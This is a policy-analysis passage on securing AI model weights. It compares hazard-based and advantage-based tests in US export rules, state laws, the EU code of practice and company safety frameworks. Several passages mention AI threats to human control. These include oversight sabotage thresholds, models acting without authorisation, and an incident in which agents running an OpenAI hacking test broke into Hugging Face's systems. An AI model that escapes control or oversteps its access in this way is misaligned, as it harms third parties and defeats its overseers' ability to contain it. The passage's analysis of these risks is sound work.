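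### A trigger set where public models stopped

The control, numbered 4E091, covered the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. A technical note shows how to count these operations. In its simple example, a model with *N* weights needs 2*N* operations to process each token (a word or part of a word) and 4*N* more to work out how to adjust the weights, so training on *D* tokens takes 6*ND* operations. By this formula, a model with a trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

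The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for choosing 10^26 operations. Controlling smaller models would have been ineffective because companies around the world already held their weights and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts also agreed that models trained with that many operations would make dangerous activities significantly easier.

These reasons concern different questions, so one number might not have suited both. The bureau acknowledged that smaller models had already shown "concerning capabilities". Under the hazard test, a smaller closed model with such capabilities would have needed protection unless the public could download something just as dangerous.

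### An exclusion that rises with open models

The rule did not apply to published weights. According to its preamble, a closed model also needed no licence if it was less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model if a better one was freely available.

The regulation itself uses a more complicated comparison. Officials or exporters first identify the most advanced published model. They then estimate *K*, the number of operations the most efficient published methods would need to train a model "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The rule covers a closed model only if its training used at least 10^26 operations and at least *K* operations.

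This floating threshold starts at 10^26 and rises once *K* passes that figure. The regulation adds that the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so the threshold was not supposed to fall, and exporters could be sure that an exempt model would stay exempt.

But *K* measures computing power, while the preamble's argument is about capability. The table uses invented values of *K* to show how the two measures can give different results for a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

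| Situation | *K* | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Open models are well behind | 5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| A huge open model overtakes the closed one | 3 × 10^26 | No |
| An open developer matches the closed model with an efficient published method | 2 × 10^25 | Yes, although anyone can download an equal model |
| A secret method makes the closed model much better than any open one | 3 × 10^26 | No, although nobody else has anything like it |

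The last two results make little sense under either test. They are also quite realistic, as DeepSeek's cheaply trained V3 and R1 models suggest. Official guidance might have corrected some of these cases, since an exporter could rely on technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask the bureau to classify a model.

The exclusion used the public baseline and ignored what a rival had built in private. If the Chinese military had secretly matched an American model, the American weights would have stayed under control. The hazard test is similar in this respect, but it would compare models on a particular harm, whereas the exclusion compared them on overall benchmarks. Officials could therefore have exempted a model that was unremarkable on average but exceptional at hacking.

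A further exemption covered closed models built on published weights. A company could download an open model and train it further with up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of *K* if that was higher, without the result becoming a controlled model. (The preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25.) The limit was the same whatever the training covered, so a company could have used this large allowance to train the model on pathogens.

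### Chips a year behind

The rule tied its limits on chips to the frontier more explicitly. Companies outside the closest American allies could apply to become "national validated end users", which let them buy large numbers of chips if they met security conditions. The rule capped the computing power each of these users could build up in any one country, and raised the cap every quarter. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these caps "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the groups of chips it expected the most advanced models to need.

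The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that each Nvidia H100 has about 16,000 units of processing performance. At that rate, a company's allocation was about 40,000 chips in early 2025, 119,000 in early 2026 and 316,000 in 2027. If the allocations did run a year behind, the 2026 figure implies that the bureau thought a leading developer needed about 119,000 chips in early 2025.

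The rule applied the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan had rejected for key technologies in 2022 to countries that were neither close allies nor opponents. That scale is hard to explain by danger alone, because if 119,000 chips could train a dangerous model in 2025, they could still do so in 2026, when the rule would have let these companies own that many.

The bureau argued that staged diffusion would give governments and developers time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the most advanced weights spread. By that reasoning, delay reduces the absolute hazard because defences improve in the meantime. Twelve months might be long enough to fix software flaws, but it is probably too short to develop defences against biological threats.

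### Whom the rule was meant to stop

The Bureau of Industry and Security considered both states and terrorist groups as possible thieves. It wanted to keep the most advanced models from "countries of concern", which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also wrote that a terrorist organisation with stolen weights might gain permanent access to everything the model could do.

The licence requirement therefore applied worldwide. Officials would by default refuse applications to send weights anywhere except 18 favoured places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could also store weights in most other countries if they took specified security measures. India and Switzerland were not on the list, although neither is a rival of the United States in the sense of the advantage test. The bureau was concerned that a copy stolen or diverted from one place could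 instantly reach any other.

The control also applied to some foreign models. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett give the example of a Chinese company that trains a model in China on chips subject to American rules. The company would have needed an American licence to transfer that model to another Chinese company in China. This requirement could only slow the model's spread, and only if the developer applied for the licence. It couldn't preserve a lead by preventing theft, since the model was already Chinese.

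Export controls also protect against theft only indirectly. A company that kept its weights in California needed no export licence for them, and a spy would ignore the licence requirement. Under ordinary export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. The bureau waived this for people employed by companies based in the United States or the favoured places, so its rule also did little about theft by insiders. The rule let customers use the most advanced models over the internet, with the weights remaining with the developer.

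### What happened to the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau began to rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it, and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The notice took eighteen months, during which the weights control formally remained in place but a company that ignored it faced little risk of penalty.

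National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule that finally deletes control 4E091 and its extension to foreign models. The bureau released the rule in mid-November 2026, to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, which it expected on 19 November. The rule replaces the chip restrictions with new ones, but the article mentions no new control on weights.

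The new restrictions mainly concern rented computing power. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a company based in a country of concern access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The Vanguard USA puts that at about 750 H100 chips. The requirement depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power, regardless of which model the customer wants to run.

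This rule would affect a state that had stolen a model and wanted to rent chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 750 of them could hold about 20 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, with little memory left to run them. That is far too few copies to serve a large economy, but it might be enough for a hacking unit. The limit therefore does more to restrain a rival's advantage than to prevent a stolen model from doing harm. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau may lack the authority for parts of the rule. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress hasn't passed, apparently because it believed it needed new powers.

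### Is training compute a good proxy?

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that federal policy rests on the mistaken assumption that an AI system's danger grows with the computing power, or compute, used to train it. Chips are easy to count and license, so controls on compute suit the agencies that enforce them. But because these agencies never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, controlling compute gradually became the goal itself rather than a proxy for preventing harm.

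Their best evidence concerns small systems. The Ukrainian military uses modest hardware to run models with only millions of weights, roughly a thousand times fewer than the smallest language models have. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is designed for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A threshold of 10^26 operations would never cover systems like these, or most of the specialised biology models that can design viruses.

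The examples are less damaging to a rule about stolen weights. A small model takes little compute to train, so a state that wants one can usually build it, if it has the data, and gains little by stealing an American copy. Training compute roughly measures what a thief saves by stealing a model. For a state short of chips, that saving is an important part of the advantage, so compute is a better proxy for relative advantage than Gupta and Reddie allow. It is less reliable as a proxy for hazard, because a terrorist group might be unable to build even a fairly small biological model.

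The Bureau of Industry and Security made a narrower claim than the one its critics attack. It called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing research which found that performance rises with compute when the model's design stays the same. It also noted that developers fix a compute budget before training. A company can therefore know in advance that a model will need protection, but it can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test. The bureau said it would consider better measures as they became available.

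But designs change. By Epoch AI's estimates, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, while developers have increased the compute used for frontier models about fivefold a year. Suppose both trends continued for two years after the rule, and 10^26 operations was a frontier figure at the start.

| Purpose of the trigger | January 2025 | January 2027 |
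|---|---|---|
| To catch models of the same capability | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| To catch models at the frontier | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

A threshold based on absolute hazard should have fallen to an eighth of its original value, and one based on the lead should have risen 25-fold. The rule's threshold could only stay the same or rise. As algorithms improved, it would have become increasingly too high for the hazard test, and it would have followed the frontier only when open models raised *K*.

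Gupta and Reddie also attribute the rule's early withdrawal to the proxy. When Commerce withdrew the rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations but did not discuss whether the dangers were real. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that nobody had to show such changes were safe because there was no agreed definition of the harm. Their description of the debate is fair, though a new administration might have withdrawn a better-defined rule too.

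One proposal defines the "weaponization" of AI by its effects. A system would qualify if someone deliberately used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it could immediately cause such harm. It would also qualify if it could create a "decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict", or materially help with any of these. The definition thus includes both absolute hazard and relative advantage, though it defines advantage more narrowly. A model that speeds up the design of commercial chips would probably fall outside it, because the proposal excludes routine commercial efficiencies.

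Gupta and Reddie want officials to apply the definition by testing systems on live benchmarks for particular dangerous tasks. This would measure hazard much better than counting operations does. But a developer who waited for a bad result might have no time to improve its security, as the sudden jump on AISI's Zero Energy range suggests. A compute threshold could still be useful for deciding which models to secure provisionally and test first.

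### Orders, memoranda and plans

The figure of 10^26 came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which makes sense for theft because a thief can remove them.

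The order applied the hazard test, with no exception for a model that a rival had matched. It used compute as a stopgap until Commerce wrote technical criteria. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological, and had to tell the government who held the weights and how the weights were protected. Gupta and Reddie describe the order as motivated by effects but triggered by inputs. That is mostly right, but the lower threshold for biology shows that the drafters had adjusted the input to suit a particular hazard.

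In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, reported on models with widely available weights. It applied the marginal version of the hazard test, asking what risks these models added to those from closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time and advised the government to monitor them. The Diffusion rule, which did not restrict open models, cited this report and concluded that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now".

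President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 separated the two tests more clearly. Its policy was to protect American AI from foreign spies to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities, which is the advantage test. A separate part covered testing whether models could assist cyberattacks or help make biological and chemical weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted the memorandum's warning that misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide" and weaken democratic institutions. The memorandum set no threshold for which model weights companies should guard.

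President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept a similar division, though with more emphasis on winning a race. It presented protecting American AI companies, talent and intellectual property as part of keeping American leadership. It also called for officials to evaluate frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Yet it encouraged developers to publish open weights, which would give rivals the same models as everyone else. Open weights can still support an American lead if foreign companies come to depend on American models, so "leadership" in the plan meant market share as well as keeping capabilities from China.

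### Distillation as a policy problem

Officials and legislators have recently paid more attention to distillation than to stolen weights. According to a release from the House Committee on Homeland Security, the director of the White House science office said in July 2026 that Moonshot might have operated a covert platform to distil American models. His statement came three months after the White House finding about industrial-scale campaigns.

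The usual complaint in US federal texts is that China is catching up. In April 2025 the House select committee on China estimated the American lead at about three months, not the 18 months often cited, according to HS Today's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The committee also thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. In April 2026 it opened a joint inquiry with the homeland security committee, whose chairman, Andrew Garbarino, accused Beijing of trying to turn American breakthroughs into its own "strategic advantage", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*.

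In the federal texts, the objection to a particular case of distillation depends on how the developer got the outputs. In its announcement, the committee accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but objected to fraudulent accounts, proxy networks, evasion of access controls and breaches of a company's terms of service. A Chinese developer could break these terms to copy a weak, harmless model, or obey them and still learn something important. Breaches of access rules are easier to check than danger or advantage, but they don't show which campaigns matter most.

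The Diffusion rule dealt with the same problem in an unusual way. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. For example, suppose training a closed teacher model took 2 × 10^26 operations and training a student mostly on its unpublished outputs took only 10^24. The student would have counted as using more than 2 × 10^26 operations and needed a licence. This treats the student as having inherited the teacher's abilities, which probably overstates what distillation can do, but it closes an obvious gap in a trigger based on compute.

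On 20 November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee published the results of their inquiry, which drew on classified briefings and a September joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The foreword accuses Beijing of using "stolen intelligence to close the gap", which is a relative advantage argument, and warns that American companies may come to depend on cheap Chinese models.

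The committees also make a hazard argument. They point out that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits. They also cite public reports that, in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, attackers can do serious damage with an open model even if it isn't the most capable in the world.

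The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Their evidence only partly supports this. By their account, GLM-5.3 matched a model that its American developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so it was still about five months behind on that task. Epoch AI estimated that the same model was six to seven months behind in hacking. The committees have a stronger case for doubting that a lag of this length is safe, because attackers can use the Chinese model as soon as it appears.

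The committees' recommendations mostly concern American use of Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees would remove such models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports another proposal, for a national programme to build American open-weight models with "lawful access" to the country's frontier models for training.

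The two tests would conflict on that last proposal. An American open-weight model distilled from a closed one might win customers from Chinese developers and reduce American companies' dependence on them. It would also give Chinese developers and criminals a free copy of some of the closed model's abilities. The hazard depends on which abilities its American developers leave in.

### Prosecuting a thief

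Prosecutors could already use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 to charge someone who stole model weights for a foreign state. The Act makes it a crime to steal a trade secret intending to benefit a foreign government, or knowing that the theft will do so. A trade secret must have economic value because others don't generally know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

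The weights of a closed model would normally qualify, but a prosecutor would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that the foreign state lacked an equal one. As in *Gorin*, the beneficiary could be an ally. This test suits a criminal law, since a thief shouldn't escape punishment just because the victim's rival was about to catch up. But it gives a company little help in deciding whether a model needs defences at SL3 or SL5.

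The table answers the four questions for the main texts. "None" under exemptions means that the text would still cover a model even if one elsewhere matched it.

| Text | Trigger | Main reasons | Exemptions | Against whom | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Dangerous capability, with compute as a stopgap | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | None | Anyone | Hazard |
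| Open-weights report, July 2024 | No threshold; advises monitoring | Risk added by publishing weights | Compares with closed models and other technology | Anyone | Hazard |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | No threshold | Keeping a lead; separately, weapons and cyberattacks | None | Foreign spies; anyone who misuses AI | Both |
| Diffusion rule, weights | 10^26 operations, rising with open models | Weapons, cyber operations, surveillance, military uses | Published weights; closed models trained with fewer than *K* operations | Countries of concern and terrorists | Hazard in its reasons, frontier in its trigger |
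| Diffusion rule, chip allocations | Computing power about a year behind the leaders | The same, plus time to develop safeguards | Higher limits for close allies | Countries of concern and whoever might divert chips | Mainly advantage |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No threshold | Leadership; separately, weapons and cyberattacks | None | Spies, insiders and other attackers | Mainly advantage |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Customer's nationality and rented computing power; weights not covered | Closing a way around chip controls | Commercial recommendation systems | Companies from countries of concern | Mainly advantage |
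| House committees' report, November 2026 | Chinese origin or illicit extraction | The American lead, dependence, cyberattacks | Lawful distillation | China, and criminals using its models | Both, mainly advantage |
| Economic Espionage Act | Theft of a trade secret for a foreign government | Protecting valuable secrets | Information already generally known | Any foreign government | Neither |

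## Which test do safety laws and company frameworks use?

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

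The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the Diffusion rule. It also defines the capabilities that create such a risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so what counts as systemic risk partly changes as those models improve. But the Act regulates these models because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large, not because of one country's lead over another.

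Commitment 6 of the Code requires developers who sign to give their models and physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity" protection, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This is the hazard test, because protection is adequate if it keeps the systemic risk from theft, unauthorised access or unauthorised release acceptable. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so replacing a model doesn't end it.

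Each developer must also set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code doesn't list states by name. A developer that expects Chinese spies must plan for them, but one that doesn't could perhaps satisfy the Code with defences against criminals and disloyal staff.

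The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that appropriate measures will often be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The standard for defences therefore rises as security methods improve, even if the model stays the same.

### Weaker than a public model

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, so the exemption uses the public baseline. Suppose an American developer had a model slightly weaker than GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The developer's model would have become exempt only when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Under the advantage test, which compares the model with what a rival state has, the reason to guard it against China would have ended as soon as the Chinese state had GLM-5.3.

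The public baseline suits the Code's purpose because criminals in Europe can use a public model but not a private Chinese one. A comparison with rivals would also have required the EU to decide which states were its rivals.

Deciding which capabilities to compare is harder. If the test is overall ability, a closed model that is average overall but unusually good at designing pathogens could be exempt. Hardly any model will qualify for the exemption if it has to be weaker than the public model at everything. The sensible reading is that the public model should be better at whatever creates the systemic risk. The Code at least compares capabilities directly, whereas the Diffusion rule converted them into training operations.

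### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

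This is a hazard test, and the figures don't change when other models improve. The law excludes information that people can get in much the same form elsewhere, but only from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so the baseline is close to having no AI at all. A model that repeats a textbook's explanation of how to grow a virus adds no catastrophic risk under the law, but the exclusion doesn't apply if the only other source is an open-weight model. California therefore has no equivalent of the EU's exemption.

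The condition about human oversight is poorly suited to theft by a state. A state's hackers might direct a stolen model closely, choosing its targets and checking its work. The attack could then fall outside the definition, even if it did more damage than one the model carried out alone.

The law requires large developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company, but the law doesn't set a required level of security. "Unreleased" presumably refers to the weights rather than the product, because otherwise a developer could stop describing its defences once it sold access to the model.

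New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It required protections against unauthorised access that could lead to such harm, including access by sophisticated actors. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's definitions. Both versions apply the hazard test, though the original's mention of sophisticated actors came closer to naming states as attackers.

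METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based on the Code and SB 53. In it, developers compare the results of their risk assessments with tiers of systemic risk. Neither the EU nor the two states set a security level, so companies make most of the decisions about protecting weights.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models.

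A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and use it. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of "the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

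Anthropic recommends different security for the two thresholds. At CB-1, a developer should be able to argue that theft of the weights won't make individuals and fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This probably requires precautions against "opportunistic theft". At CB-2, the argument also has to cover well-resourced attackers, which probably requires something like RAND's SL4, a level meant to stop most operations by the most capable states, but not their top-priority ones.

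These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to them on its own. For both thresholds, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it adopted in 2025. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), ASL-3 security was not meant to stop states that specifically target the company. Anthropic therefore promises much less security than it thinks a CB-2 model needs.

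In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. It reasoned that the danger at the lower weapons threshold came from many people getting an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. By that reasoning, the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. The argument follows from a hazard test based on novices, but it would be strange under the advantage test because a rival state needs only one such employee.

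OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has similar thresholds, called High and Critical. A model is High in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can fully engineer or synthesize a biological threat without human intervention once connected to equipment. High models need security controls. OpenAI says it will halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards and security.

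Both companies compare their models with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses 2021, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for CB-2. A model that crosses one of these thresholds therefore stays across it, even after Chinese developers match it or publish a better one. The thresholds themselves apply the hazard test, because they don't compare a model with current public models.

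OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for harm than California's SB 53. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with lesser harms.

Google DeepMind applies the hazard test too. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to address severe risks from the capabilities of frontier models. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, reports that the company considers protecting the weights essential because a thief can remove most safeguards from a stolen copy. The April 2026 update raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This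 level adds measures against "insider threats and well-resourced non-state actors" to RAND's SL2, which is meant to stop professional attackers who make only a moderate effort.

Defences at that level would probably not keep out a determined state, so Google DeepMind's choice makes most sense if the company thinks the main danger is theft by criminals or terrorists.

The update also created Tracked Capability Levels, which require some assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a full threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) says it already applies some security before models reach that point. These early measures partly address the problem that models can go from failing a dangerous task to passing it within a single generation.

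### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no threshold for hacking in its table. Its four thresholds cover the two kinds of weapons, models that might sabotage human oversight, and automated research. Claude Mythos Preview could therefore be the best model in the world at hacking without reaching a threshold for that ability, although Anthropic restricted access to it anyway.

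Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human intervention
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

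Neither condition refers to other developers' models. What counts as "well-protected" can still change over time, since a target considered hardened in 2025 might not be in 2027. But that threshold, like the hazard, depends on the state of defences rather than on a rival's capabilities.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, making GPT-6 Astra the first model the company had placed at that level.

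Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer through a hardened browser, which only had to open a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

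These are OpenAI's own tests. AISI's Zero Energy results support the same conclusion, but Irregular found that Astra solved none of its "Elite" challenges. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only a browser and an operating system in detail. The designation is probably right as a precaution, since a mistaken designation would mostly mean extra security.

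OpenAI says little about theft of the weights. *Path to Astra* lists two pathways to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. A thief would be a malicious user, but most of the safeguards OpenAI describes for that pathway, such as account monitoring and filters, don't work on a stolen copy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does mention stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training.

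Recent events help to explain the emphasis. In July, agents running an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a large run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training, mainly to contain the company's own models.

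Some of these defences also keep thieves out. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains frontier models on clusters with no live internet access. A spy would have more trouble copying weights from such a cluster, at least without an insider's help. But OpenAI can't provide the same degree of isolation for the copies that serve customers.

Restricting who may use a model makes theft more attractive to anyone who would be refused access. In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and offered it only to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

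It isn't clear which attackers OpenAI's defences could stop. The Preparedness Framework promises protection against "external and internal adversaries" and lists sound general practices, such as limiting access and keeping security staff on call. It doesn't mention states or commit to one of RAND's security levels. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it is "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these", which seems fair. The published framework also has no list of controls for Critical models. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

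OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, also applies the hazard test, because it defines the risk of cyber offence partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". When the document came out in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) stressed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

### Models that automate AI research

Companies have had to explain why they guard models that speed up AI research, since such models aren't weapons. Anthropic cites both absolute hazard and relative advantage. Its threshold covers models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power".

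A balance of power is a relation between countries, so this phrase makes relative advantage part of the test. But Anthropic doesn't say that any particular country should stay ahead. A sudden American gain would disrupt the balance as much as a Chinese one, and might be just as likely to start a war. Anthropic also cites an absolute hazard, that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

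The recommended defences fit the hazard test better. A developer should be able to argue that no group of users, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Anthropic adds that developers who accept a credible safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. Under the advantage test they would have to, because a theft by Chinese developers with excellent safeguards could still erase the American lead.

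Anthropic again suggests roughly SL4 security, but top-tier states would surely give high priority to stealing a model that automates AI research, which points to SL5. The company also plans ambitious research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched these projects.

OpenAI's reasons are almost entirely about hazard, and they don't mention China or a national lead. A model is High in self-improvement if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can do superhuman research by itself, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI fears that dangers, including risks to "maintaining human control of the AI system itself",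 would then emerge faster than its staff could find and control them.

ConductAtlas reports that Google DeepMind recommends particularly high security for models with critical abilities in machine-learning research. When the company updated its framework in February 2025, it said the uncontrolled spread of such abilities could make it hard for society to manage the pace of AI development. This is a concern about absolute hazard, and it applies to spread among allies as well as rivals.

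The companies also disagree about how fast is too fast. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, a year of normal progress combines a threefold increase in computing power with a threefold gain in efficiency, or 3 × 3 = 9 times in all. At double speed, a year brings 9² = 81 times. OpenAI's Critical threshold of five times the speed would bring 9⁵, or about 59,000 times, if the same baseline applied. (Each company also has another way to reach its threshold. Anthropic's is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.)

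These differences also matter under the advantage test. At the pace of 15 points a year used earlier, a four-month lag equals 5 points. If the victim's research doubles in speed and the rival stays four months behind, the lag equals 10 points, and at five times the speed it equals 25. A developer concerned about a national lead would want to strengthen its security long before its models reached OpenAI's Critical threshold.

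A revision that Anthropic made in July 2026 separates the tests further. The company would not consider the doubling threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace and the tools restored it, there would be no runaway acceleration, so this position might be reasonable under the hazard test. But a rival without the tools would be working at half the pace, and could double it by stealing the model.

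### When competitors are less careful

In its first policies, Anthropic promised to reduce the "absolute risk levels" of its models, whatever other developers did. It abandoned that approach in February 2026. It now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

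Two parts of the policy now depend on comparisons with competitors. First, if Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, it may still go ahead partly because its own models add relatively little risk. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and both its board and the trust that helps to oversee the company must approve the report. Second, if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

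The case for safety has to cover theft of the weights, so without a significant lead Anthropic could go ahead with a model that it couldn't protect from a state. It has still promised to maintain ASL-3, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. It also promises to match its relevant competitors' safety measures if all of them have strong ones.

OpenAI's narrower clause lets it lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The clause appears to cover weight security, since OpenAI elsewhere counts security controls among its safeguards.

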